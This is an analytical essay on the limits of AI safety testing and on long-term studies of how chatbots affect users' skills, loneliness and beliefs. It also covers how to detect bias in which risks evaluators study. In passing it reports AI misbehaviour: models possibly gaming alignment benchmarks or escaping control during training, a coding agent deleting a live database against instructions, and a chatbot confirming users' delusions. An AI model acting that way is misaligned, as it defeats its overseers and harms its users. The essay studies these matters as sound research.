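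Whether a test detects a precursor ability before the dangerous one appears depends partly on how often developers test. If the precursor appears three months earlier and a developer tests every six months, there is only a 50% chance of a test falling between the two. More frequent tests would fix this, but they would not help if both abilities appeared together, which Barnett and Thiergart say could happen if a single underlying improvement produced both.

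Better tools can have the same effect even when the model stays the same. In an early test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. After researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A developer relying on the first result would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

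Misuse by people is easier to test for, at least in principle, than harm the model might cause on its own. Testers need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model, and they can have advantages attackers lack, such as a version without safety training. If the model itself is the danger, testers would need to find every ability it might use on its own. Testing a finished model may also be too late, since it could already have escaped control during training.

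Barnett and Thiergart argue convincingly that a good test result cannot guarantee safety. Their claim that more thorough testing cannot overcome these limits "within the current paradigm" (measuring capabilities from observed behavior) is less convincing, because most decisions need something weaker than a guarantee. The combined results of many tests could still raise or lower the estimated likelihood of a danger.

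By September 2026, the evidence on loss of control was still weak. Cotra (2026) describes the science as "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, and finds no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a period of months, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development.

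Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it. Companies' current claims are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR, which carries out such investigations and would benefit from demand for them, but the proposal would also make METR's own mistakes easier to catch.

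Supporters of testing can reply that tests of current models still give early warning. Barnett and Thiergart largely agree, writing that evaluations can show which jobs AI may soon automate, demonstrate possible misuse, and give governments shared evidence to act on. A test can also mark the latest point at which a developer must act, although they warn against waiting for it. In a recent example, OpenAI partially paused training, in part because of preliminary evidence of Astra's hacking ability.

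Early warnings can correctly predict progress but misjudge its speed. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The trend, drawn from years of comparable METR results, had correctly indicated that agents would soon handle much longer tasks. Testers have no similar record of whether models would resist human control.

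## Studies that follow people over weeks or months

A tester can inspect the result of an agent's long task as soon as the agent finishes, but harm to a user may not be detectable until much later. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a doctor who follows an incorrect AI diagnosis and a doctor who gradually loses the ability to diagnose. A hospital can find the error in one patient's record, but to detect the loss of skill it has to observe the same doctor working without AI before and after a period of using it.

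Technical researchers have published few papers on such effects. The existing studies vary greatly in duration, and the best-controlled ones are the shortest.

### Fifteen minutes with an AI assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments on whether using AI makes people worse at working without it. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for sessions of about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants solved fraction problems in two experiments and answered reading questions in the other.

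In each experiment, about half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and all participants worked on the same three final problems alone. They could skip any problem, and Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after AI vs. never had AI | Skipped, after AI vs. never had AI | Effect on solving, in standard deviations |
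|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% vs. 74% | 20% vs. 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% vs. 77% | 10% vs. 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% vs. 89% | 8% vs. 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more people who were weak at fractions. The second experiment used a short test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and both groups lost about 12% of their participants. The gap between the groups in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the gap in skipping could easily be due to chance.

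In the second experiment, 61% of the participants who had an AI assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. The people who used it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group. The groups had scored about the same on the initial test, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

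The control group had also practiced on 11 problems while many people with AI were copying answers, so the AI group's lower scores could reflect missed practice instead of lost ability. Either would be a concern for a student, but missed practice in a new task is weak evidence on whether AI erodes a skill an experienced worker already has. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. They warn that it could build up over months or years of use, but only a much longer study could confirm that.

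### Four weeks with a chatbot

The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab lasted much longer, at 28 days. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Surveys measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

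People who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and socialized less, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. But the researchers did not control how long people talked beyond the five-minute minimum, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and then used the chatbot more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the fall.

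Random assignment does allow a comparison of text and voice. Among people who spent the same amount of time per day, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. The advantage shrank with heavier use, especially for the neutral voice. The comparison is weaker because the voices also led people to talk for longer, so an analysis that adjusts for time no longer compares purely random groups.

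The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

By the formula from the advertising experiments, researchers would need about 14,400 people to detect a rise in loneliness of 0.05 standard deviations if they only compared two groups at the end. They would need fewer if they also surveyed people at the start, because most of the differences in loneliness between people exist before the study. If r is the correlation between a person's first and last scores, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r². In the four-week trial, the regression coefficient linking the two scores was 0.88. If the correlation was similar, about 3,200 people would be enough.

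People's lives change more over a year, so the first score predicts the last one less well. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.6, the study would need about 9,200 people. A longer study therefore needs more participants, unless the effect grows.

### Doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Because hospitals already record what doctors find, researchers can study doctors' skill without giving them a special test.

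A 2025 study of four Polish centers raised concern that using AI could erode doctors' skills. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before their centers introduced it and in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

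A longer Norwegian study found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped, across 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

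| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically clear. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the examinations without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be right if doctors lose some attentiveness during periods when they use AI and recover it after they stop.

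The Norwegian study does not rule out a lasting loss, however. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors reached the last phase an average of two years after their first examination in the study, so they might have improved with practice, which could hide a loss caused by AI. This study was not randomized either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order.

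Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that slower mental arithmetic matters little when calculators are reliable, but argue that language models make more mistakes than calculators and affect broader abilities, such as critical thinking. AI did not noticeably improve detection by the experienced Norwegian doctors, so it would not have made up for a loss of skill.

Interviews can reveal changes that nobody thought to measure. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year studying 42 cancer-care professionals whose hospital system had introduced AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster, and early measures of quality improved. But after a few months, one specialist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Such remarks are a good guide to what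 to test next, but they do not show how much skill the specialists lost.

### What users approve of at the time

A developer can look for signs of harm in conversations it already has, without waiting a year. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to find conversations that might "disempower" users by leading them to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' delusions about surveillance or wrote their romantic messages word for word.

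About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user had taken an action that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

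Sharma and colleagues analyzed many people's conversations, but privacy restrictions limited them to looking at each one separately, so they could not follow anyone over time. They could not tell, for example, whether 1,000 severe conversations came from 1,000 people who had one each or from 20 people who had 50 each. The 20 people would be in much greater danger of lasting harm.

They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. That share was also above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. This makes sense, because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, unlike people who have come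 to believe in a conspiracy.

The ratings do not prove that users prefer harmful answers, because few conversations get a rating and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Training on approval may not make the problem worse, either. Sharma and colleagues took a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer, and used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. The share of disempowering answers changed little.

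Immediate and later benefits clearly differed in the persistence experiments, where people with AI solved more problems at first but fewer afterwards. In the Norwegian study, AI helped inexperienced doctors without a clear loss later. In the chatbot trial, people spent the most time with the engaging voice, but its users did no worse than those who used text. Users' approval is therefore an unreliable guide to later benefit, and it seems most likely to mislead when they cannot recognize the harm themselves.

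### Can simulated users replace real ones?

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, released in October 2026 by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tests how chatbots treat people but involves no users. It draws on 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks to define 809 behaviors. Some are desirable, such as encouraging a student to reason independently, and others are harmful, such as claiming to understand a user better than other people do.

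Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested ten chatbots, each in 4,854 conversations. For each behavior being tested, one AI model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model played the user for up to six turns and put pressure on the chatbot at planned moments. A third model judged whether the behavior occurred.

The chatbots showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviors in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behavior only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student facing a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but wrote the whole essay when pressed.

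The chatbots were tested under pressure, so these results do not estimate how often they behave this way in ordinary use. The automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases compared, but the experts often disagreed with one another about the same conversations. One group of tests, on whether a chatbot imposes its own judgment on a user's plans, had a pass rate of zero for harmful behavior. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the scoring before they attribute this result to the models.

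Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect scoring of a chatbot's behavior would give only a proxy for its effect on users. In an essay on measuring AI's psychological and social effects, the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, compares this kind of research to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. A chatbot's flattery may increase the risk of dependence, but a behavior that testers do not score could matter more.

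A benchmark could substitute for a study of people if models that score better also leave their users better off. The evidence for this link is strongest for learning. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which high school students who practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it, while a version designed to guide them reduced the harm. ImpactBench gives higher scores for similar guidance, so its learning scores probably measure something that matters to students.

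The evidence on loneliness is less encouraging. In the chatbot trial, the text version was empathetic in 47% of its messages, compared with 29% for the neutral voice version, and more often reminded people of the value of human connection. A benchmark would probably have rated the text version higher, yet with the same daily use, people who used it were slightly lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. A chatbot can therefore score better on its behavior while its users fare slightly worse, although the trial doesn't show that empathy did harm, because the versions also differed in other ways.

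ImpactBench is therefore useful for comparing models quickly and deciding which behaviors to study in people. It cannot yet show how many users a model harms or how severe the harm is.

### Why results may arrive after the model is gone

The studies cover very different lengths of time and depend on different kinds of access.

| Study | Time covered | Random assignment | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
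| Liu and colleagues: persistence | About 13–15 minutes | Yes | Paid online participants |
| Fang and colleagues: loneliness | 28 days | Voice and topic, not chatbot use itself | Participants and OpenAI's cooperation |
| Polish study of doctors | Three months before AI, three after | No | Hospital records |
| Pedersen and colleagues: doctors | More than three years in all | No | Doctors and a national registry |
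| Ehsan and colleagues: cancer care | One year | No | Long cooperation with clinicians |
| Sharma and colleagues: disempowerment | Single conversations from one week, plus a year of rated ones | No | A developer's private records |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues: ImpactBench | Up to six turns | No people involved | The models themselves |

A study that takes three months to prepare, follows people for a year and takes three months to analyze would finish after 18 months. If new models came out every two and a half months, the interval between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, seven would have appeared by then. Even a four-week trial with the same preparation and analysis time would finish after two newer models had come out. If releases were six months apart, the year-long study would still finish three models behind. The company may also have retired the model that participants started with before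 the study is finished.

Publication can add years to a study. *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, by Reiss, reports that the Polish data come from September 2021 to March 2022, but Medical Brief notes that the study did not appear until August 2025. The delay matters less for a medical device that changes slowly than for a chatbot. The Norwegian doctors used version 2 of the same detection software throughout their study, while a chatbot's users might get several new models in that time.

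Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Liu and colleagues paid their participants $15 an hour, or about $3,900 in total. At that rate, the time people spent talking in the four-week trial would have cost about $37,000. Researchers who followed existing users for a year would not have to pay for their conversations, but twelve ten-minute surveys would cost $30 per person, or $276,000 for 9,200 people, before staff costs and replacements for people who drop out. A large developer or funder could afford that, but the study would still take a year.

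Access can be harder to get than money. According to the Center for Humane Technology, Character.AI, whose chatbots act as companions, gives researchers no way to test its models automatically. Developers' own researchers face limits too. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study change over the year. Ehsan and colleagues advised clinicians on AI projects for months, expecting nothing in return, before the clinicians trusted them enough to take part.

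Some findings should still apply after the model studied is replaced. If people learn less when they copy answers, they will probably also learn less with the next model, unless it refuses to give complete answers. Researchers can also reuse their surveys and scoring methods. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they used to classify conversations, and researchers can use ImpactBench to test a new model on the same scenarios as an old one. A year-long study can also test the chatbot service instead of a single model, letting participants move to new models as ordinary users do. It would then measure the effects of using the service for a year, although it could not show which model had caused them.

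Estimates of how common a harm is generalize less well. In ImpactBench, the best model avoided harmful behavior in social relationships 83% of the time and the worst only 17%, so a result for one model may not hold for another. Rates can also change within a single service. Among the rated Claude conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic had released new models around that time, but the people giving ratings may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause.

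## How to tell whether evaluation effort is biased

Studies that follow people for a year are slow and expensive, so even an unbiased evaluator might run only a few. Judging whether the field runs too few requires knowing how an unbiased evaluator would divide the same budget.

### What an unbiased portfolio looks like

In this example with invented numbers, two risks are equally serious, but one is easier to test for. Spending x million dollars on tests for a risk is worth 100 × (1 − e^(−kx)), where k is 1 for the easier risk and 0.2 for the harder one. For both risks, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before.

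An unbiased evaluator spends each dollar where it adds the most value. Further spending adds 100k × e^(−kx) per million dollars, which starts at 100 for the easy risk and 20 for the hard one. The easy risk should therefore get all the money until its rate falls to 20, after ln 5 (about 1.6) million dollars. From then on, the evaluator keeps the two rates equal by giving the hard risk about 83 cents of every further dollar.

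| Total budget | Easy risk | Hard risk | Hard risk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $0 | 0% |
| $2 million | $1.7 million | $0.3 million | 16% |
| $5 million | $2.2 million | $2.8 million | 57% |
| $10 million | $3.0 million | $7.0 million | 70% |

The ideal share for the hard risk rises as the field grows, so an imbalance at one moment is weak evidence of bias. Giving the hard risk 16% is ideal with $2 million, but the same split with $10 million would lose a quarter of the achievable value. Even if k were only 0.02 for the hard risk, it should get about 60% of the $10 million, because there would be little left to learn from the easy tests.

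The illustration assumes that test results stay useful. If new models made all earlier results useless five times a year, a $10 million annual budget would amount to five separate $2 million budgets, and 16% would again be correct.

### Four tests

Since nobody knows the real values of k, an analyst has to look for bias indirectly. Four tests could help.

| Question | Data needed | Result that would count against bias |
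|---|---|---|
| Does effort follow measurability, after accounting for importance and tractability? | Money or staff time per risk, and independent ratings of all three qualities | Equally important and tractable risks get similar effort, however easy they are to score |
| Does effort jump when a cheap new metric appears? | Several years of effort before and after, for that risk and a comparable one | Effort grows no faster than for the comparable risk |
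| Did the added effort come from other risks? | Budgets or staff time inside organizations | Work on other risks continues as it would have without the new metric |
| Do incidents come disproportionately from untested areas? | Incident records, test coverage and amount of use, in the same categories | Untested areas cause no more harm per use than tested ones |

### Comparing effort with importance

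To answer the question about measurability, an analyst could take a list of risks and estimate this equation:

log(effort) = a + b₁ × importance + b₂ × tractability + b₃ × measurability + error

Tractability is how much progress further work on a risk would bring. If the ratings run from 1 to 5 and b₃ is 0.3, a risk that is one point easier to measure gets about 35% more effort than another risk of equal importance and tractability. A precise estimate of b₃ close to zero would be evidence against bias.

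A similar study of genes, *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018), showed that a few chemical, physical and biological properties largely explain which genes scientists study. These properties, together with knowledge about related genes in other species, predict the number of papers on a gene and its funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

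*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* tested 45 factors that might affect which genes researchers highlight in their papers. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a plasmid, a ring of DNA used as a laboratory tool, was available. An analyst of AI risks could likewise measure how easy each risk is to test by recording whether software can score the test and how many hours it takes, instead of asking for opinions. But tools also become available because people already work on a subject, so the analyst should record how measurable each risk was before the effort being explained began.

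Nobody appears to have run this regression on AI evaluations, and the closest comparison uses company disclosures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged, and compared the results with experts' ratings of each risk's severity. The correlation between acknowledgment and severity was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment.

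Measurability bias could produce this result, but so could companies' concern for their reputations. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged "competitive dynamics", the risk that developers race ahead at the expense of safety. A company has an obvious reason not to admit to that. Governments have less reason to avoid the subject, and *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found it in 251 of 684 federal documents. The study of companies also leaves out leading developers that are not publicly listed, and a company may test for a risk without disclosing it.

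Hung and colleagues compared the federal documents with experts' views of how vulnerable each sector of the economy is. Gaps tended to occur where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. But Hung and colleagues warn that a mismatch does not prove neglect. For example, experts consider finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any group of risks mention finance. General financial laws, which the data set leaves out, may cover some of the gap.

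Even with much better data, this kind of comparison can be hard to interpret. Medical researchers can estimate how many years of healthy life people lose to each disease. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011) report in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* that an analysis of 1996 spending found this measure explained 39% of the variation in NIH funding. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* puts the average at about 15%, using 26 diseases and various years from 1994 to 2019.

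The rest of the variation might reflect scientific opportunity, politics or habit. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, found that a disease's funding in 2019 mostly followed its funding in 2008. After they controlled for 2008 funding, disease burden had no statistically significant relationship with 2019 funding. AI evaluators might also keep testing for a risk because they already have the staff and software for it. An analyst could control for past effort, but this would hide any measurability bias that had influenced it.

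### Where importance ratings could come from

The severity ratings in the study of companies come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The 272 participants rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information as most severe. These five averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little.

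The Delphi study asked how severe each risk would be if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce it, and the average ratings fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. It did not ask how tractable the risks are. A larger fall might mean that a risk is more tractable, but risks with higher initial ratings also have more room to fall.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of research areas in AI reliability and security. Each expert rated a subset of the 105 areas. Tests for weapons of mass destruction, for deception and related behavior, and for hacking all ranked among the five most promising areas. If these ratings are right, heavy spending on such tests may be justified, even though weapons and hacking tests are relatively easy to score.

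Only three or four people rated each of these three areas. If one person had rated the importance of tests for weapons of mass destruction one point lower, that area would have dropped from second place to fifth. The survey also deliberately left out research on social factors, so it has no rating for studies of how chatbots affect their users over time.

Neither study asked whether a risk should get more effort than it gets now, which is closer to what a funder needs to know. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which 59 people answered in February 2026, asked this about the efforts of the community working on existential risk. Forty-three wanted more resources for work on scenarios in which people use AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly toward fewer resources for work on takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned toward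 more.

Commenters objected that the organizers had invited people with similar views. They also found the question ambiguous, because some respondents might have wanted everything to grow while others imagined dividing a fixed budget. A much broader survey of over 4,000 AI researchers by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation suggests that existential threats are not their main worry.

Ratings of importance depend on who gives them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that experts' familiarity with AI safety concepts correlated with how they perceived the risk. Learning the concepts may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. The contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also did not all agree on how to rank the research goals it lists. An analyst should therefore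 repeat the regression with ratings from several groups and see whether b₃ stays similar.

### What could mislead the comparison

**Measurability is part of tractability.** O'Brien and colleagues defined an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". An analyst who controls for tractability therefore also removes some of the effect of measurability, which could make a bias look smaller than it is. But leaving tractability out would count a sensible preference for productive work as bias. The analyst could report the findings with and without tractability, but it would be better to ask experts separately how much an evaluation's result would change decisions and how easily testers could get that result.

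Past work on evaluating a risk can also make it look tractable. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalog of benchmarks, finds that the most visible ones cluster around "historically tractable or canonical risks". Some of those risks may seem tractable because they already have benchmarks.

**Experts may give higher ratings to risks they can study.** O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area. Because the answers were anonymous, the team could not check whether respondents favored their own fields. If they did, an easily measured risk with many researchers would be rated as important, and the regression would wrongly attribute the effort spent on it to its importance.

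How a survey defines severity can have a similar effect. In the Delphi study, catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine harm on this scale coming from a security failure than from gradual social change.

"Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI, ranked 20th in severity but eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list. The small number of studies on dependence might look reasonable given the severity ranking, but it looks more like neglect given the experts' concerns. The two questions also went to different groups, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew well.

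**Outsiders can't see private tests.** Suppose public work takes 80 staff-years for an easy risk and 20 for a hard one, and companies do another 100 privately. The hard risk gets 20% of the public work, but its share of the total could be anywhere from 10%, if all the private work is on the easy risk, to 60%, if all of it is on the hard one.

### When a cheap metric appears

A sudden change in how easily a risk can be measured avoids some of these problems, because the analyst can compare the same risk before and after the change. The cancer study applied this idea across diseases by comparing cancers that had quick surrogate endpoints with cancers that did not. For AI, an analyst would choose a metric with a known release date, then compare the risk it measures with a similar risk it does not cover. Suppose that after the release, the number of studies per year rises from 10 to 30 for the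 first risk and from 10 to 16 for the second. General growth in the field would account for six of the 20 additional studies of the first risk, leaving 14 that might be due to the metric.

An unbiased evaluator would also respond to a better test, so an increase in spending is not necessarily a sign of bias. Suppose a new method raises k for the hard risk in the illustration from 0.2 to 0.5. An evaluator with $2 million should then raise spending on that risk from $0.3 million to $0.9 million. One with $10 million should cut it from $7.0 million to $6.2 million, because the better tests achieve most of the possible value with less spending. A rapid shift of spending toward the new metric would therefore be more suspicious in a well-funded field. It would be most suspicious if the metric made scores cheaper to produce without improving decisions.

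*The De-democratization of AI* (2020) compared AI research before and after 2012, when a neural network did far better than its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in images. The study estimated how much large technology companies would have published at leading AI conferences without this result. Actual publications were close to the estimate before 2012 and exceeded it by around 180 in 2019. But the ImageNet result also showed that neural networks worked, which gave companies a reason to do more research whatever they thought of the benchmark. To test for measurability bias, an analyst would need a metric whose release did not also change people's view of the danger.

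A better design uses differences in cost that arise by chance. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that humans happen to share some genes with laboratory mice. Those genes are cheaper to study, so scientists collected data on them first. Diseases for which early data pointed to a promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases for which early attempts had failed. The design shows both whether the available data changed what scientists studied and whether following it led to worse results.

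The October 2026 release of ImpactBench, which uses simulated users, allows a before-and-after comparison for AI evaluations. Over the next few years, an analyst could compare the growth of research on dependence with that of research on a similar harm that ImpactBench does not cover. The analyst should count studies of people separately, because growth only in automated tests would mean that researchers had responded more to the metric than to the risk. Lawsuits or news reports about dependence could also increase research on it, which would make the result harder to interpret.

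### Where the added effort came from

To find out whether new tests displaced other work, an analyst needs to know how the same staff and money were used before. Each risk's share of work across the field can't show this, because shares also change when new money arrives. The most useful evidence would be records of staff hours spent on each risk at each lab and institute, compared with those of a similar organization that did not adopt the new tests.

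Publication records offer an easier way to check whether a new benchmark draws researchers away from other safety work. Suppose 40 researchers publish their first paper using the benchmark. If 30 of them had never worked on safety before, the benchmark probably brought new people into the field. If 30 had been running studies of users and stopped, it probably displaced that work.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics, published between 2020 and 2025. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of the ethics papers, and only about 1% of the safety papers study people. Tracing the researchers' earlier work could show whether any of them had moved from studying people to using automated tests, which these percentages can't show.

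The analysis would have to cover several years, because comparing only the year before a new metric with the year after could miss a delayed change. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 research directions through 323 events since 2005, finds that money and research attention rarely change at the same time and that one tends to follow the other by years.

Slow work can also be neglected even if no one moves funding. In a later version of their paper, Hoelzemann and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people searched for valuable projects. Revealing the value of one attractive project led participants to free-ride more on each other's searches, so they generated less new information and made fewer breakthroughs. Funders of AI evaluations might likewise support the same promising benchmark and leave others to develop tests for risks that are harder to measure.

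### Incidents in untested areas

A present danger that evaluators neglect may show up in incident records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares 487 public records about AI agents with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks that use hidden instructions to hijack an agent. Every InjecAgent case has an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures without one. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Failures without an attacker make up 87 of the 184 records (47%) in which someone suffered actual harm.

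InjecAgent therefore misses an important way agents cause harm. But its developers built it to test for attacks, so other benchmarks may cover accidents. Kumar and colleagues also warn that their registry cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail, because it is not a random sample and does not record how many agents were in use.

Incidents could be concentrated in untested areas because testing prevents them in the tested ones. Suppose two areas would each have 100 incidents without testing, and tests prevent 80 of those in one area. The untested area would then account for 100 of the 120 remaining incidents. This would be a reason to test it too, but only if similar tests were possible there at a reasonable cost.

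Some incidents are outside the scope of the tests for good reasons. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), more than a third of the labeled incidents did not fit a list of security weaknesses in language models. Many involved other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition. Other incidents call for remedies outside the model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, recommends measures such as age checks and safer product design.

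The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that sorts reported incidents by severity and by the same 24 risks as the Delphi study. The share of incidents involving fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025. An AI system does the sorting, and a pilot check in June 2026 compared AI classifications with two experts' classifications on only 10 incidents.

All these records depend on someone recognizing a harm and reporting it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limitations of such data. A deleted database is obvious, but a gradual loss of skill may never be recorded as an incident, and risks from future systems have produced no incidents yet. The incident test can therefore reveal neglect of visible, present harms, but a low count is weak evidence about delayed effects or future systems.

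### What published data can already support

Researchers could use published data to roughly compare effort with importance, because the Delphi ratings, the incident tracker and the study of companies all use the same 24 risks. They would still have to sort the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed by risk, record how easily testers can score each risk, and collect new ratings of tractability.

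With 24 risks, the analysis could reliably detect only a strong bias. It would have an 80% chance of finding a relationship between measurability and effort if the correlation remaining after accounting for importance and tractability were at least about 0.57. A result near zero would not rule out a moderate bias, and any result would apply only to published benchmarks.

Researchers can already run the before-and-after test on benchmarks and papers, since both have dates, although its conclusions would also be limited to public work. Incident records are good enough to find gaps in particular sets of tests, as Kumar and colleagues did, but not to measure bias across the field. Tracing authors' publications over time could show whether some researchers left other subjects, but a full test of displacement needs data on budgets and staff hours that labs and funders have not published.

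## What funders and labs can do, and the evidence for each measure

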